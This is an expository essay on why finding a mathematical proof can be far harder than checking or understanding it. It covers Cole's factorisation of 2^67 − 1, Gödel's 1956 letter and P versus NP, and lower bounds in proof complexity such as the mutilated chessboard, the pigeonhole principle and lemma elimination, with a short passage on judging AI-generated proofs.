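# Finding a mathematical proof and understanding one: why the two difficulties can grow at different rates

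## Finding, checking and understanding a proof

A mathematical proof is an argument that derives a statement from axioms, the agreed starting assumptions of a subject, and from results already proved. Finding the argument, checking that its steps hold and understanding why it works are different tasks, though everyday speech does not distinguish them. Their difficulty can differ greatly. Mathematicians may search for decades for a proof of a few pages that a specialist can then read in a morning, and a computer can confirm a proof that no person has ever followed.

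### Three costs

The *finding difficulty* of a statement is the work it takes to produce a proof of it. The *checking difficulty* of a given proof is the work of confirming that each step is valid. The *understanding difficulty* is the work a particular reader must do to grasp why the proof succeeds, including learning the concepts it uses. This depends on the reader as much as on the proof. The same page may take a specialist ten minutes and a student a year. In *Mathematics in the age of AI*, the mathematician Terence Tao (2026) similarly separates generating a proof from verifying, explaining and digesting it, and expects a backlog of AI-generated proofs at each later stage.

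Avigad (2026) writes in *Mathematical Understanding* that it is not unusual for mathematicians to feel that they have verified a proof line by line without fully understanding it. He quotes Henri Poincaré, who held that most people want to know why the steps "are linked together in one order rather than in another".

One of Avigad's examples is small enough to try. The numbers 5 = 2^2 + 1^2 and 13 = 3^2 + 2^2 are each a sum of two squares, and so is their product, 65 = 4^2 + 7^2. The same holds for every such pair, and one line of school algebra proves it:

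(a^2 + b^2)(c^2 + d^2) = (ac − bd)^2 + (ad + bc)^2

Anyone can multiply out both sides in a couple of minutes and still have no idea where the right-hand side came from. Another proof uses the Gaussian integers, numbers of the form a + bi where a and b are whole numbers and i^2 = −1. The norm of a + bi is a^2 + b^2. The norm of a product equals the product of the norms, so if two numbers are norms, their product is a norm as well. The odd-looking formula follows from the rule for multiplying a + bi by c + di. This proof takes more work for a reader who has never met i, but it also explains more.

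Mathematicians mostly write *informal proofs*, prose mixed with symbols, which skip the steps a trained reader can supply. A *formal proof* spells out every step in a fixed symbolic language so that a program can check it. Software for writing and checking formal proofs, such as Lean, is called a *proof assistant*. Avigad describes the standard view as holding that an informal proof is correct if and only if it warrants the existence of a formal one. But a formal derivation can be extremely long, and a single error invalidates it, so it is hard to see how it could be the basis for anyone's confidence in an informal proof. Avigad answers that people gain confidence by understanding the proof. Understanding a long argument can therefore be an easier way to become confident in it than checking every step by hand.

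Proof assistants automate the step-by-step checking of proofs, and AI has recently reduced the work of translating proofs into formal language. Cosme Llópez (2026), in *A Software Infrastructure Proposal for Mathematical Research with AI Agents*, points to the formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that AI agents completed in eleven days of largely autonomous work. He adds that understanding what the proof establishes, and deciding whether the formal statement matches what people meant, do not get easier at the same rate. For example, suppose someone wants to prove that a number N is composite, meaning a product of two smaller whole numbers, and enters the goal as "there are whole numbers a and b with ab = N". The program will accept a = 1 and b = N. The proof is valid but does not show that N is composite, because the person forgot to require that both numbers exceed 1.

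### Cole's factorisation of 2^67 − 1

In 1644 the French friar Marin Mersenne published a list of exponents n for which he took 2^n − 1 to be prime. The list included 67. According to PrimePages' *193707721*, Édouard Lucas showed in 1876 that 2^67 − 1 is in fact composite, but he did so without finding its factors. The American mathematician Frank Nelson Cole supplied them in a paper he read on 31 October 1903:

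2^67 − 1 = 147,573,952,589,676,412,927 = 193,707,721 × 761,838,257,287

To check this by hand, a reader doubles 2 sixty-six times, subtracts 1, and then multiplies a nine-digit number by a twelve-digit one. The multiplication takes 9 × 12 = 108 single-digit products and some adding up, and a careful schoolchild could do it in an hour.

Finding the factors takes much longer. The simplest method, trial division, is to divide the number by each prime in turn until one divides it exactly. About 10.7 million primes lie below 193,707,721. A person doing one long division a minute, ten hours a day, would need about 49 years to reach the answer.

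Cole did far better, and *On the Factoring of Large Numbers* (Cole, 1903) explains how. From known theorems and some preliminary calculation, he knew that every factor of 2^67 − 1 has the form 1608k + 1 or 1608l + 1207, which leaves two candidates in every 1,608 numbers. The smaller factor is 1608 × 120,465 + 1, so a searcher who tried these candidates in order would reach it on trial 240,930, after roughly 400 of those ten-hour days. Cole could discard most candidates without dividing, using a table he had compiled of "quadratic remainders". Each of these numbers rules out half of the possible factors, so 24 of them cut sixteen million numbers down to one or two. He searched the first sixteen million numbers this way and found nothing, because the smaller factor is about twelve times as large as that limit.

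He then tried instead to write the number as a difference of two squares, s^2 − d^2, which equals (s + d)(s − d) and so gives both factors. He worked out which remainders s could leave when divided by various small numbers, and this narrowed the possible values of s to 48 evenly spaced sequences. One of these was s = 1,323,536,760x + 1,160,932,384, and x = 287 gave the answer.

How long all this took is uncertain. The writer Eric Temple Bell reported that Cole told him "three years of Sundays". Bell also reported that Cole presented the result without a word, multiplying out the numbers at the blackboard to vigorous applause. In *Hunting Prime Numbers*, the historian Leo Corry is wary of both stories. He knows of no source for the figure except Bell, and the American Mathematical Society's *Bulletin* does not mention the applause.

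A reader who has done the multiplication knows for certain that 2^67 − 1 is composite, but not that its two factors are prime, which takes a separate proof. The reader also can't explain why 2^61 − 1 is prime when 2^67 − 1 is not, or how anyone could have found these factors, and is no better able to factor the next number of this kind. How many of these gaps count as failures to understand the *proof* depends on the standard. In a narrow sense none do, since a product of two numbers greater than 1 is composite and the reader has checked that 2^67 − 1 is such a product. For Avigad, understanding a proof also involves seeing how someone could have discovered it, so the reader still has Cole's remainders and squares to work through.

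Lucas had already shown that 2^67 − 1 is composite without finding its factors. In its modern form, his test takes 65 squarings of numbers up to 21 digits long, with a division after each. That is far less work than searching for factors, but anyone who doubts the result has to repeat the whole calculation, so checking takes about as much work as finding. Cole's proof took much more work to find than Lucas's, but it takes much less to check. The large gap between finding and checking in this example therefore comes from producing the *factors*, not from proving that the number is composite.

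### How the costs grow

Comparing how the work of finding an answer and the work of checking it grow requires a family of problems with a measure of size, not just one large number. One example is factoring n-digit numbers that are each the product of two primes of about n/2 digits. Trial division may have to try divisors up to about 10^(n/2), while checking a proposed answer by long multiplication takes about (n/2)^2 single-digit products.

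| Digits in the number | Range of divisors to search | Single-digit products to check |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10^10 | 100 |
| 40 | 10^20 | 400 |
| 80 | 10^40 | 1,600 |

The work of checking, shown in the last column, has *polynomial growth*, meaning that it stays below some fixed power of n, in this case the square. The search range has *exponential growth*, meaning that adding a fixed number of digits multiplies it by a fixed factor. Here it grows tenfold with every two digits added.

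Two tasks have an *asymptotic gap* when the ratio of the work they require grows without limit as the problems get larger. If F(n) is the work of finding a proof and C(n) the work of checking it, F(n)/C(n) eventually exceeds any fixed number. A constant factor is a smaller obstacle. A clerk who is ten times slower than a colleague is ten times slower at both 20 digits and 80, and ten such clerks can make up the difference. Adding computing power barely helps against exponential growth, since a machine a million times faster lets trial division handle numbers only twelve digits longer in the same time.

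The table overstates the gap, though, because it uses trial division, a poor method, and the difficulty of finding factors should be measured by the best one. The best published methods for ordinary computers grow more slowly than exponentially but still faster than any polynomial. Nobody has published a polynomial-time method for these computers or proved that none exists. Shor's algorithm would factor numbers in polynomial time on a quantum computer of a kind that engineers have yet to build. The recent factoring of a 270-digit number, with help from Anthropic's model Claude, came from coordinating computing capacity and involved no new algorithm, according to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Reports Rumors of AI Cryptography Breakthrough Spark Frenzy* (2026). The same article relays speculation that an AI company had found a much faster method. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson,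 whose blog post had set off the speculation, rejected the idea that any lab had a practical polynomial-time method, as EconoTimes reported in *Aaronson Rejects Rumors of Practical RSA-Breaking Factoring Method* (2026). So the asymptotic gap between finding and checking is a well-supported but unproven assumption for factoring, which belongs to NP, the large class of problems with quickly checkable answers.

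### From checking to understanding

As theorems get harder, the effort needed to find a proof may grow much faster than the effort needed to understand one that somebody else has found. Whether it does depends on the proof and the reader.

For a person to understand a proof, a reasonably short one has to exist. Avigad mentions that computer searches in combinatorics have produced proofs that run to terabytes, which no person will read. Even where a short proof exists, the reader has to work through the one they are given, which may be longer. Aryal (2026), in *Studying proof data with proof theory*, measured how much of the logical compression available to them formal proofs use, and found that AI-written proofs use 31% of it, against 73% for mathlib, the main community library for Lean. Among proofs that call no automation, the gap narrows to 55% against 86%.

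The reader also needs to learn the concepts a proof uses. In the factoring example, this takes a fixed amount of effort that doesn't affect the asymptotic comparison, because long multiplication works the same way at 20 digits and at 2,000. Research mathematics may well be different. If each harder theorem requires new concepts, the effort of learning them grows with the difficulty, and it could conceivably grow as fast as the effort of finding the proof. There is no general theorem either way, partly because understanding is hard to measure. Divisions and multiplications are easy to count, but understanding has no agreed unit, and the best substitute is probably the hours a given reader spends.

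How fast the two difficulties grow matters to anyone who has to judge an AI system's mathematics. Such a person is usually a *bounded judge*, a person or program that must accept or reject a claim with far less time or knowledge than whoever produced it. Tao describes collections of open problems that already hold dozens of AI-generated proof submissions. A substantial number of these have no expert who has volunteered to vouch for them, and several of the people who submitted them say they are not qualified to do so. If the difficulty of understanding proofs grows slowly, bounded judges could keep up with a much stronger prover, given decent explanations. If it grows about as fast as the difficulty of finding them, a judge would need nearly the prover's own ability. Both situations may occur at once. Osano (2026), in *Ascertaining Learning*, a study of university mathematics teaching, argues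 that a person can oversee some AI output with quick, limited checks, but that other output takes nearly as much skill to verify as to produce.

The question in its present form comes from a comparison of two schemes for supervising AI. In debate, two AI systems argue for and against an answer and a weaker judge decides, so the judge only has to follow an argument. HCH is an idealised tree of people who each have little time and delegate subquestions to further copies of themselves, and these people have to find the argument on their own. If finding a proof and understanding one get harder at the same rate, the two schemes should succeed or fail on the same problems. If finding gets harder faster, debate could still succeed on problems where HCH fails.

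## Why searching for a proof can cost far more than checking it

### Gödel's letter

On 20 March 1956, the logician Kurt Gödel wrote to the mathematician John von Neumann and asked how fast the work of finding a proof has to grow. *Von Neumann, Gödel and Complexity Theory* (Urquhart, 2010) reports that the letter came to light only around 1989. By then, computer scientists had been studying much the same question, known as P versus NP, for almost two decades.

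Alonzo Church and Alan Turing had shown in 1936 that no algorithm can decide, for every formula of first-order logic, whether it has a proof. (First-order logic is the standard formal language for reasoning with "for all" and "there exists".) Gödel added a limit on length. Given a formula F and a number n, does F have a proof of n symbols? A machine can always settle this, because there are only finitely many strings of n symbols to try. Gödel (1956), in *Kurt Gödel to John von Neumann*, wrote ψ(F, n) for the number of steps the machine needs and took the worst formula for each n:

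φ(n) = the largest value of ψ(F, n) over all formulas F

He wanted to know how slowly φ(n) could grow for the best possible machine. He wrote that it has to grow at least as fast as kn for some constant k, and he knew of no stronger bound.

If φ(n) grew only like kn or kn^2, Gödel thought, a machine could take over "the mental work of a mathematician concerning Yes-or-No questions", apart from the choice of axioms (Peter Clote's translation, reproduced in Buss (2021), *Gödel and the Lengths of Proofs*). A mathematician would choose n so large that, if the machine found no proof, further thought would be pointless. A machine that took n^2 steps, at a billion steps a second, would need about 17 minutes to find a proof of a million symbols or establish that none exists.

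Gödel considered this entirely possible, partly because similar savings occur elsewhere. One of his examples from number theory was deciding whether any square number leaves a given remainder when divided by a prime. For remainder 5 and the prime 1009, trial and error could take 504 squarings. But the law of quadratic reciprocity lets us swap the two primes here, so the answer is the same as for whether any square leaves the same remainder as 1009 when divided by 5. That remainder is 4, which is 2^2, so the answer is yes. Gödel also wondered about testing whether a number is prime, and his optimism there was justified when Manindra Agrawal, Neeraj Kayal and Nitin Saxena published a polynomial-time test in 2004.

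### Checking a string and trying them all

A formal proof of the kind Gödel had in mind is a list of formulas, each of which is either an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule, such as inferring B from A and "if A then B". A program can check the list by comparing each line with every pair of earlier lines. A proof of n symbols has at most n lines, so there are at most n^3 comparisons, each of which takes at most about n steps. Even this inefficient method needs only about n^4 steps, and checking takes far fewer if each line is labeled with the earlier lines it follows from.

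Trying every string takes far more work than checking one, because an alphabet of 20 symbols gives 20^n strings of length n. At 100 symbols, barely enough for one line of ordinary mathematics, checking a string takes at most about 100 million steps, but there are about 10^130 strings to try. The machine Gödel hoped for would have to cut the work from N, the number of strings, to something like log N.

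### NP and NP-completeness

*P* is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time. *NP* is the class in which every "yes" has a certificate that a computer can check in polynomial time. Gödel's problem belongs to NP because the proof itself is the certificate. The size of the problem has to include n as well as the length of F, since otherwise the proof could be far longer than the question. Every problem in P is also in NP. The P versus NP question is whether every problem in NP is also in P.

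The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow gives the example of looking for 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another (*Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown*, Computational Complexity, 2026). Checking a proposed group means looking up 300 × 299 / 2 = 44,850 friendships. A network of a billion people has more than 10^2,000 groups of 300, and nobody knows a method significantly faster than trying them all. The general problem, with groups of any size, is *NP-complete*: it is in NP, and a polynomial-time method for it would give one for every other problem in NP.

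Searching for proofs is NP-complete too, roughly because a machine that could quickly tell whether a short proof exists could also tell whether these people include a group of 300 who are all friends. A formula can have all the friendships as its premises and the existence of such a group as its conclusion. If the group exists, a fairly short proof can list its members and their 44,850 friendships. If it doesn't, the conclusion does not follow from the premises and the formula has no proof of any length. Buss (1995) proved in *On Gödel's theorems on lengths of proofs II* that deciding whether a formula has a proof of k symbols is NP-complete even in propositional logic, which has only connectives such as "and", "or" and "not".

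These are yes-or-no problems, but a fast method for solving them would also find the proofs. The searcher asks whether F has an n-symbol proof that starts with the first letter of the alphabet. If the answer is no, the searcher tries the second letter, and so on until the answer is yes. The searcher then finds each later symbol the same way, keeping the symbols already found. With an alphabet of 20 symbols, this takes at most 20n questions, each of which is also a problem in NP.

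Gödel's letter gives no proof that φ(n) must grow at least as fast as kn, but Buss proved it using a formula that refers to itself. Suppose a machine M could always decide within δn steps, for some small fraction δ, whether a formula has a proof of at most n symbols. Buss constructs a formula F stating that M does not accept F within δn steps. If M accepts F within that time, F is false and has no proof, so M is wrong. If M does not, F is true, and Buss shows that it has a proof of at most n symbols, so M is wrong again. Keeping the proof that short is the hard part, because it has to describe M's whole computation. A careless description would grow like n^2, so Buss divides the machine's memory into blocks of about log n symbols.

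Buss also proved that even a machine that always guesses the right proof, and only has to confirm it, needs roughly n/log n steps. That is only a factor of log n below his minimum for finding a proof. Most computer scientists believe the true gap is much larger.

### What depends on P ≠ NP

If P ≠ NP, no method finds n-symbol proofs in polynomial time. For any search method and any power of n, there are infinitely many lengths n at which some formula takes longer than that power. Checking a proof takes only polynomial time, so the gap between search time and checking time outgrows every power of n.

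If P = NP, some method finds the proofs in polynomial time. Finding might still take n^10 steps where checking takes n^2, so the ratio would grow with n, but never faster than a fixed power of n. Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) recalls a joke from 2000, when the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for each of seven famous problems. The joke was that anyone who proved P = NP would collect all seven million dollars, because they could use the result to solve the other six problems.

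P versus NP was still open in early December 2026, although AI had settled several related questions that autumn. One of them concerned how much longer searching takes than checking. The NP-complete problem 3-SAT asks whether n variables can be set to true or false so that they satisfy a list of conditions such as "x or y or not z". Trying every combination takes 2^n attempts. In 1999, Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps for some constant c > 0, and other researchers derived many results from this *exponential time hypothesis*.

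In late October 2026 models at OpenAI and Anthropic refuted it. The running time of OpenAI's algorithm, as given in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), is a polynomial multiplied by 2 to a power of order

n log log n / √(log n)

Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presents another algorithm, which also counts the solutions. A month later, Cook's *An elementary refutation of ETH* (2026) reported a simpler refutation.

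The exponent in OpenAI's bound still grows almost as fast as n, so the bound is far from polynomial. The new algorithm is also useless at any size a computer can handle. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that it tries every combination on all inputs with fewer than 2^131,071 variables and clauses. It also doesn't improve on the best methods for NP problems such as the travelling salesman problem, because translating them into 3-SAT adds too many variables. A related result slightly speeds up the search for anything that a machine can guess and then check. For proofs, it is faster than trying every string only if checking n symbols takes barely more than n steps.

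Evidence in the other direction came in November, when OpenAI and Anthropic each proved VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP. It concerns the *permanent* of an n × n grid of numbers, a sum with the same terms as the determinant but no minus signs. Their proofs show that the number of additions and multiplications needed to compute the permanent grows faster than any power of n. The proved minimum still grows more slowly than an exponential, and the gap between finding and checking proofs could also grow at such an intermediate rate. In *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Aaronson (2026) raised his confidence in P ≠ NP to 96%, having lowered it from 97% to 95% after the October refutation.

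Aaronson and Fortnow disagree about how close a proof of P ≠ NP is. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, wrote on 25 November that he felt for the first time that a proof was "not far". OpenAI had just proved a lower bound on the work needed to multiply matrices, which he had never expected to be much easier than proving P ≠ NP. Eight days later Fortnow wrote in Computational Complexity that he did not expect to see a proof in his lifetime. Proving P ≠ NP requires showing that every efficient algorithm fails, including every possible setting of a neural network's weights, and he sees no good way to do that. This is a real obstacle, but Fortnow admits he has misjudged AI before. In 2022 he thought it was a long way from filling in the details of his proofs, and within five years it was finding proofs itself.

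### From the hardest formulas to real theorems

Even a proof of P ≠ NP would concern only the hardest formulas of each length, which are of no particular interest to mathematicians. Computational Complexity's *AI and Intro Theory* (2025) notes that software can often solve, or nearly solve, practical cases of satisfiability and the travelling salesman problem, both NP-complete.

Typical formulas may also be hard. Computer scientists call this *average-case hardness*, and nobody has derived it from P ≠ NP. In 1995 Impagliazzo described a possible world, Heuristica, where P ≠ NP but NP problems are easy on average. Cryptographers need more than average-case hardness, because they must be able to produce problems that are almost always hard, for example by multiplying two large random primes and asking for the factors. For theorems, it is unclear what to average over, because most random strings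 of symbols mean nothing and mathematicians choose questions that seem interesting and within reach.

Buss's theorem concerns proofs of a given length, and a proof ten times as long might be much easier to find. In 2019, Albert Atserias and Moritz Müller addressed this possibility for *resolution*, a simple system with a single rule: from "A or x" and "B or not x", infer "A or B". They proved that, unless P = NP, no algorithm can always find a resolution proof in time polynomial in the length of the shortest one, even if it can return a longer proof. Many satisfiability programs build resolution proofs internally. The result concerns the worst case, and richer systems need separate arguments.

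For a single theorem, growth rates may not matter, because a constant factor alone can make the search too long. In 1973 Leonid Levin described a *universal search* that runs every possible program at the same time, giving a program of L bits about 1/2^L of the computing time. The search checks each candidate proof that a program prints and stops at the first one that passes. If some program of L bits finds proofs in t(n) steps, universal search takes about 2^L × t(n) steps, plus the time for checking. The factor 2^L does not depend on n, so asymptotically no method is faster. If P = NP, Levin's search already finds n-symbol proofs in polynomial time, and nobody has to discover a new algorithm.

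But for a program of 1,000 bits, or about 125 typed characters, the constant is roughly 10^301. A proof that P = NP might therefore have no practical use. *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* (Basu and Sabin, 2026) quotes a cryptographer who makes the same point about breaking codes.

Instead of searching like this, mathematicians and AI models borrow methods from similar problems, guess which intermediate results would help and drop approaches that look hopeless. In Levin's terms, they start with a long and useful program that universal search would have to find by chance. This makes 20^n a poor estimate of the work needed to find a real proof. The theorems still apply to them, however. A trained network that runs in a reasonable time is an efficient algorithm, so if P ≠ NP, it will fail to find proofs for some formulas that have short ones. Those formulas may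 not be ones that anyone cares about. Fortnow writes in Computational Complexity that, apart from breaking codes, people are running out of real-world problems for which they would still need P = NP.

Some mathematicians take the history of real theorems as evidence for P ≠ NP. The number theorist Jared Duker Lichtman did so in October 2026, after an OpenAI model found a short proof that his field had missed for decades, according to 新智元's *OpenAI破译数论百年悬案，揭开P≠NP重大线索！千禧年神题逼近了* (2026). This evidence is weak because a single theorem can't show how difficulty grows. Decades of failure also show how hard the proof was for people to find, whereas P versus NP concerns the best possible method. The OpenAI model was evidently better at finding this proof than the human experts.

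### Can complexity theory measure inherent difficulty?

The philosophers Walter Dean and Alberto Naibo think that results of this kind do bear on real mathematics. Dean and Naibo (2024), in *Artifical intelligence and inherent mathematical difficulty*, argue that discovering proofs is an inherently difficult problem and that the successes of AI so far do not count against this. They set out the argument step by step in a later post, Dean and Naibo's *Artificial Intelligence and Inherent Mathematical Difficulty (summary)*:

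1. The difficulty of discovering proofs is approximately the computational complexity of deciding, in general, whether a statement follows from given axioms.
2. For a wide range of mathematical theories this complexity is high. With axioms strong enough for ordinary number theory no algorithm can do it, and even for whole numbers with addition alone, some short statements have only impractically long proofs.
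3. Problems of high complexity are inherently difficult to decide, in the general case, on any computer that people can build.

They conclude that advances in AI will not change the inherent difficulty of settling significant open questions.

Step 2 needs no unproved assumption, but only because it allows proofs of any length. Mathematicians mostly hope for proofs they could write down and read. Gödel's version of the problem, which limits proofs to n symbols, is closer to what they want, but its difficulty depends on P ≠ NP.

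The more serious objection is to step 1. The general problem has infinitely many instances, but mathematicians want answers to particular ones. Dean and Naibo anticipated this objection and replied by looking at what automated methods had achieved. Their examples were the Robbins problem in algebra, which a theorem prover solved in 1996, a 2016 result about colouring Pythagorean triples, and a 2024 improvement, made with the help of a language model, to a bound in combinatorics. In their view, none of these was a significant open question, and all were solved by forms of brute-force search. Each was also equivalent to a statement that some number has an easily checked property, so a machine could try 0, 1, 2 and so on until it found one. Such a search cannot establish a claim about all numbers, such as Goldbach's conjecture that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes.

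This reply has been out of date since 20 November 2026, when, as Basu and Sabin report, an Anthropic mathematician presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis produced with Claude's help. The hypothesis is equivalent to a claim about all numbers, and it is on the Clay Institute's list, which Dean and Naibo used as a guide to significance. Dean and Naibo had allowed for this possibility. "This statement has a proof" is a claim that something exists, so a machine that searches through proofs instead of numbers can also settle claims about all numbers.

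Buss had reasoned in the opposite direction in his 2021 lecture. He started from the premise that mathematics is inherently difficult for people and machines, "even working in concert", and added that some of this difficulty takes the form of questions about proofs of moderate length. From this he concluded that Gödel's problem has no feasible solution. Because Dean and Naibo infer the difficulty of mathematics from the complexity of a general problem, using either argument to support the other would be circular. Buss's premise also looks less secure now that machines are finding proofs that people had sought for decades.

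Complexity theory can measure how difficulty grows across a specified family of statements. It can't rank individual theorems by difficulty, because for any provable statement there is a program that prints a proof and finishes almost at once. How hard the Riemann hypothesis is to prove depends on what the searchers already know and how they use it.

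## How lemmas and new concepts shorten proofs

The work of checking a formal proof grows only modestly with the proof's length, but that length depends on which rules and definitions the proof may use. The same fact can have a proof of a few lines in one system, while in another every proof of it is too long for anyone to write down.

### The mutilated chessboard

Saw two diagonally opposite corners off a chessboard, and 62 squares remain. Can 31 dominoes cover them, if each domino covers two neighbouring squares? They can't, and the proof takes two lines:

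1. Each domino covers one black square and one white square, so 31 dominoes cover 31 of each.
2. Opposite corners have the same colour, so the board has 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other.

In 1964 the computer scientist John McCarthy called this puzzle a tough nut for theorem-proving programs. A program usually receives it as a propositional formula. Each of the 108 places where a domino could lie gets a variable that is true if a domino lies there. For every square, one condition requires at least one domino to cover it, and others forbid any two from doing so. None of the 344 conditions involves colour. A person working on plain squared paper would have to come up with the colours, and *Clausal Proofs of Mutilated Chessboards* (Heule, Kiesl and Biere, 2019) points out that a program has to as well.

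A proof by resolution, the one-rule system from the previous section, starts from the conditions and keeps combining "A or x" with "B or not x" into "A or B" until it reaches a contradiction. Suppose h and v are the two dominoes that could cover one of the remaining corners, and g is another domino that would overlap h on the next square. The conditions include "h or v" and "not h or not g", so the rule gives "v or not g", which means that if g is in place, v must be too. The whole proof consists of facts like this about particular dominoes.

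In *"Planar" Tautologies, Hard for Resolution* (2001), Dantchev and Riis proved that on a 2n × 2n board every such proof has at least 2^(cn) lines, for some constant c > 0, settling a conjecture McCarthy had made 35 years earlier. They treat a proof as a game in which Adversary pretends to have a covering and Prover asks about individual dominoes, remembering some answers and forgetting others. Prover wins when the remembered answers break a condition.

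To win, Prover has to confine the flaw to smaller and smaller parts of the board. At some point the suspect region takes up a fixed fraction of the board, and Prover must remember the answers all along its border. The number of these answers is proportional to n. Adversary chooses partly at random, so the chance of meeting any one such set of answers shrinks exponentially with n. Prover therefore needs a planned move for exponentially many sets, each of which corresponds to a line of the resolution proof.

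Programs run into this growth on quite small boards. Heule and colleagues report that no program at a 2018 competition solved the two largest cases, 19 × 19 and 20 × 20, within 5,000 seconds. *Apply All, Prove Once* (Bryant, Battleman and Heule, 2026) reports that the solver Kissat proves the 20 × 20 case, but with more than 65 million clauses, the "or" statements that make up these proofs.

The short proof needs a way of counting as well as the colours. Heule and colleagues note that the formula can include the colours if we keep only some of its conditions: at least one domino on each square of the more common colour, and at most one on each of the other squares. Resolution proofs stay exponentially long, because dropping conditions can't shorten a proof. But the proof becomes easy in a system that can add inequalities. On the ordinary board, 32 of the inequalities add up to "at least 32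 dominoes" and the other 30 add up to "at most 30", which is a contradiction.

There is another short proof. If a covering contains two horizontal dominoes, one directly below the other, two vertical dominoes can cover the same four squares instead. A proof may therefore assume that no such pair occurs. Ruling out this pattern and one other leaves exponentially fewer arrangements, and Heule and colleagues proved the 20 × 20 case in 7,598 steps. They found the argument by studying proofs that a program had generated, so a useful shortcut can be one that people don't already know.

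Bryant and colleagues instead define new variables that keep a running count of the horizontal dominoes crossing from each column to the next. Each domino has a weight of 1 or 2 according to colour, and only the remainder after division by 3 is kept. Since 2 and −1 are equivalent when dividing by 3, the remainder tracks the surplus of one colour over the other. It is the same at every column until the last, where it produces a contradiction. The researchers devised these counters themselves, without the solver. They also prove reusable lemmas about blocks of the board. For boards of about 380 × 380 and larger, the proof has fewer clauses than the formula that states the problem.

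### Pigeons and holes

Once the squares have colours, the chessboard becomes a case of the pigeonhole principle: if n + 1 pigeons sit in n holes, some hole holds at least two. The principle can also be written as a propositional formula, with a variable p(i, j) that is true if pigeon i sits in hole j. The formula's length grows like n^3.

Haken (1985), in *The intractability of resolution*, proved that no polynomial bounds the length of resolution proofs of these formulas, and the minimum length in fact grows exponentially. Such results also hold outside puzzles. *Associativity of Multiplication Is Hard for Resolution* (2026) gives an exponential lower bound for the fact that (xy)z = x(yz), encoded for circuits that multiply n-bit numbers. No search strategy lets a solver based on resolution avoid this growth, but the bound is too weak to rule out a manageable proof for 64-bit numbers.

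The computer scientist Stephen Cook found a way around Haken's obstacle before Haken proved that it existed. His 1976 note, *A short proof of the pigeon hole principle using extended resolution*, uses a form of resolution that allows new abbreviations. *Polynomial Size Proofs of the Propositional Pigeonhole Principle* (Buss, 1987) explains a version of the idea by Cook and Robert Reckhow. Suppose that n + 1 pigeons have separate holes among n. If we remove the last pigeon and the last hole, and move any other pigeon in that hole to the one the removed pigeon left, then n pigeons have separate holes among n − 1. Repeating this eventually puts two pigeons in separate holes when there is only one hole, which is impossible.

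After each round, a new variable q(i, j) abbreviates "pigeon i now sits in hole j". It is true if pigeon i was already in hole j, or if pigeon i was in the last hole and the last pigeon was in hole j. With these abbreviations, the proof for n holes grows like n^7. Without them, each statement about one round expands into three statements about the round before, so its length triples each round and the whole proof grows like n^4 × 3^n, where 3^n is about 3.5 billion for 20 holes.

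Cook and Reckhow used this example to illustrate how much abbreviations seem to save. Buss then found a polynomial-size proof that doesn't need them. It uses ordinary propositional logic, which allows more complicated formulas than resolution does, and it counts occupied holes in binary. The count rises by at least one with each pigeon, so n + 1 pigeons would occupy more than n holes. The hard part is keeping the formulas for the additions short, which Buss did with a technique from circuit design. *Quasipolynomial Size Proofs of the Propositional Pigeonhole Principle* (Buss, 2015) showed that even Cook and Reckhow's original idea works without abbreviations, in proofs whose size grows faster than any polynomial but far more slowly than 3^n.

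The enormous expanded proof therefore showed only that one way of removing the abbreviations was bad. Haken's theorem is much stronger because it covers every resolution proof. Nobody has proved a comparable result for all proof systems. Krajíček explains in *The Cook-Reckhow definition* that P ≠ NP would follow if every proof system had propositional truths without polynomial-size proofs, so proving that every system does is at least as hard as proving P ≠ NP.

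### The cost of removing lemmas

A lemma is a statement that we prove once and can then use repeatedly. Suppose we know that 1 is "good" and that whenever x is good, so is x + 1. To show that 1,025 is good, we could apply the rule 1,024 times. Or we could apply the rule twice to prove the lemma that if x is good, so is x + 2. Applying this lemma twice gives another for x + 4, and so on. The tenth lemma covers x + 1,024, and a single use of it finishes the proof. Each extra lemma doubles the distance, so n lemmas replace 2^n applications of the rule.

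Bryant and colleagues measured how much sharing lemmas shortens proofs for a family of graph-colouring problems in which each lemma uses the previous one several times. For the largest graph, the proof took 248,343 steps with shared lemmas and 1,653,905 without.

Gerhard Gentzen proved that lemmas are never necessary in first-order logic, because any proof can be rewritten without them. In 1979 Richard Statman and Vladimir Orevkov showed how much longer the rewritten proof can be. Orevkov's *Lower bounds for lengthening of proofs after cut-elimination* constructs a sequence of formulas whose proofs with lemmas grow only in proportion to k, the formula's position in the sequence. Without lemmas, the proofs outgrow 2^k, 2^(2^k) and every other tower of exponentials of fixed height. The sixth formula has a proof of at most 253 lines with lemmas, but a resolution proof needs at least 10^19,200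 clauses.

The saving is larger than in the example above because lemmas can be about what other lemmas achieve. But Orevkov (1984), in *Upper bounds for lengthening of proofs after cut-elimination*, proved that the proof left after removing lemmas is at most as long as a tower of exponentials with about one level for each different line in the original proof.

### Boolos's curious inference

The philosopher George Boolos found an example in 1987 in which even first-order lemmas are not enough. Benzmüller, Fuenmayor and colleagues (2022) set it out in *Who Finds the Short Proof?*. With their symbols read as 1 and "add 1", the premises are:

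- f(x, 1) = 2
- f(1, y + 1) = f(1, y) + 2
- f(x + 1, y + 1) = f(x, f(x + 1, y))
- 1 has property D
- If x has property D, so does x + 1

The conclusion, that f(5, 5) has property D, is easy to see because we can start at 1 and keep adding 1 until we get there. But f grows extremely fast. f(1, y) is 2y, f(2, y) is 2^y, and f(3, y) is a tower of y twos. f(5, 3) is a tower of 65,536 twos. Boolos showed that a first-order proof without lemmas needs on the order of f(5, 5) steps, far more than there are atoms in the universe.

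He also gave a short proof, which goes roughly as follows. A set is *inductive* if it contains 1 and contains x + 1 whenever it contains x. A number is *reachable* if it belongs to every inductive set. For each x, S(x) is the set of all y for which f(x, y) is reachable.

1. S(1) is inductive. f(1, 1) is 2, which is reachable. If f(1, y) is reachable, so is f(1, y + 1), which is only 2 larger.
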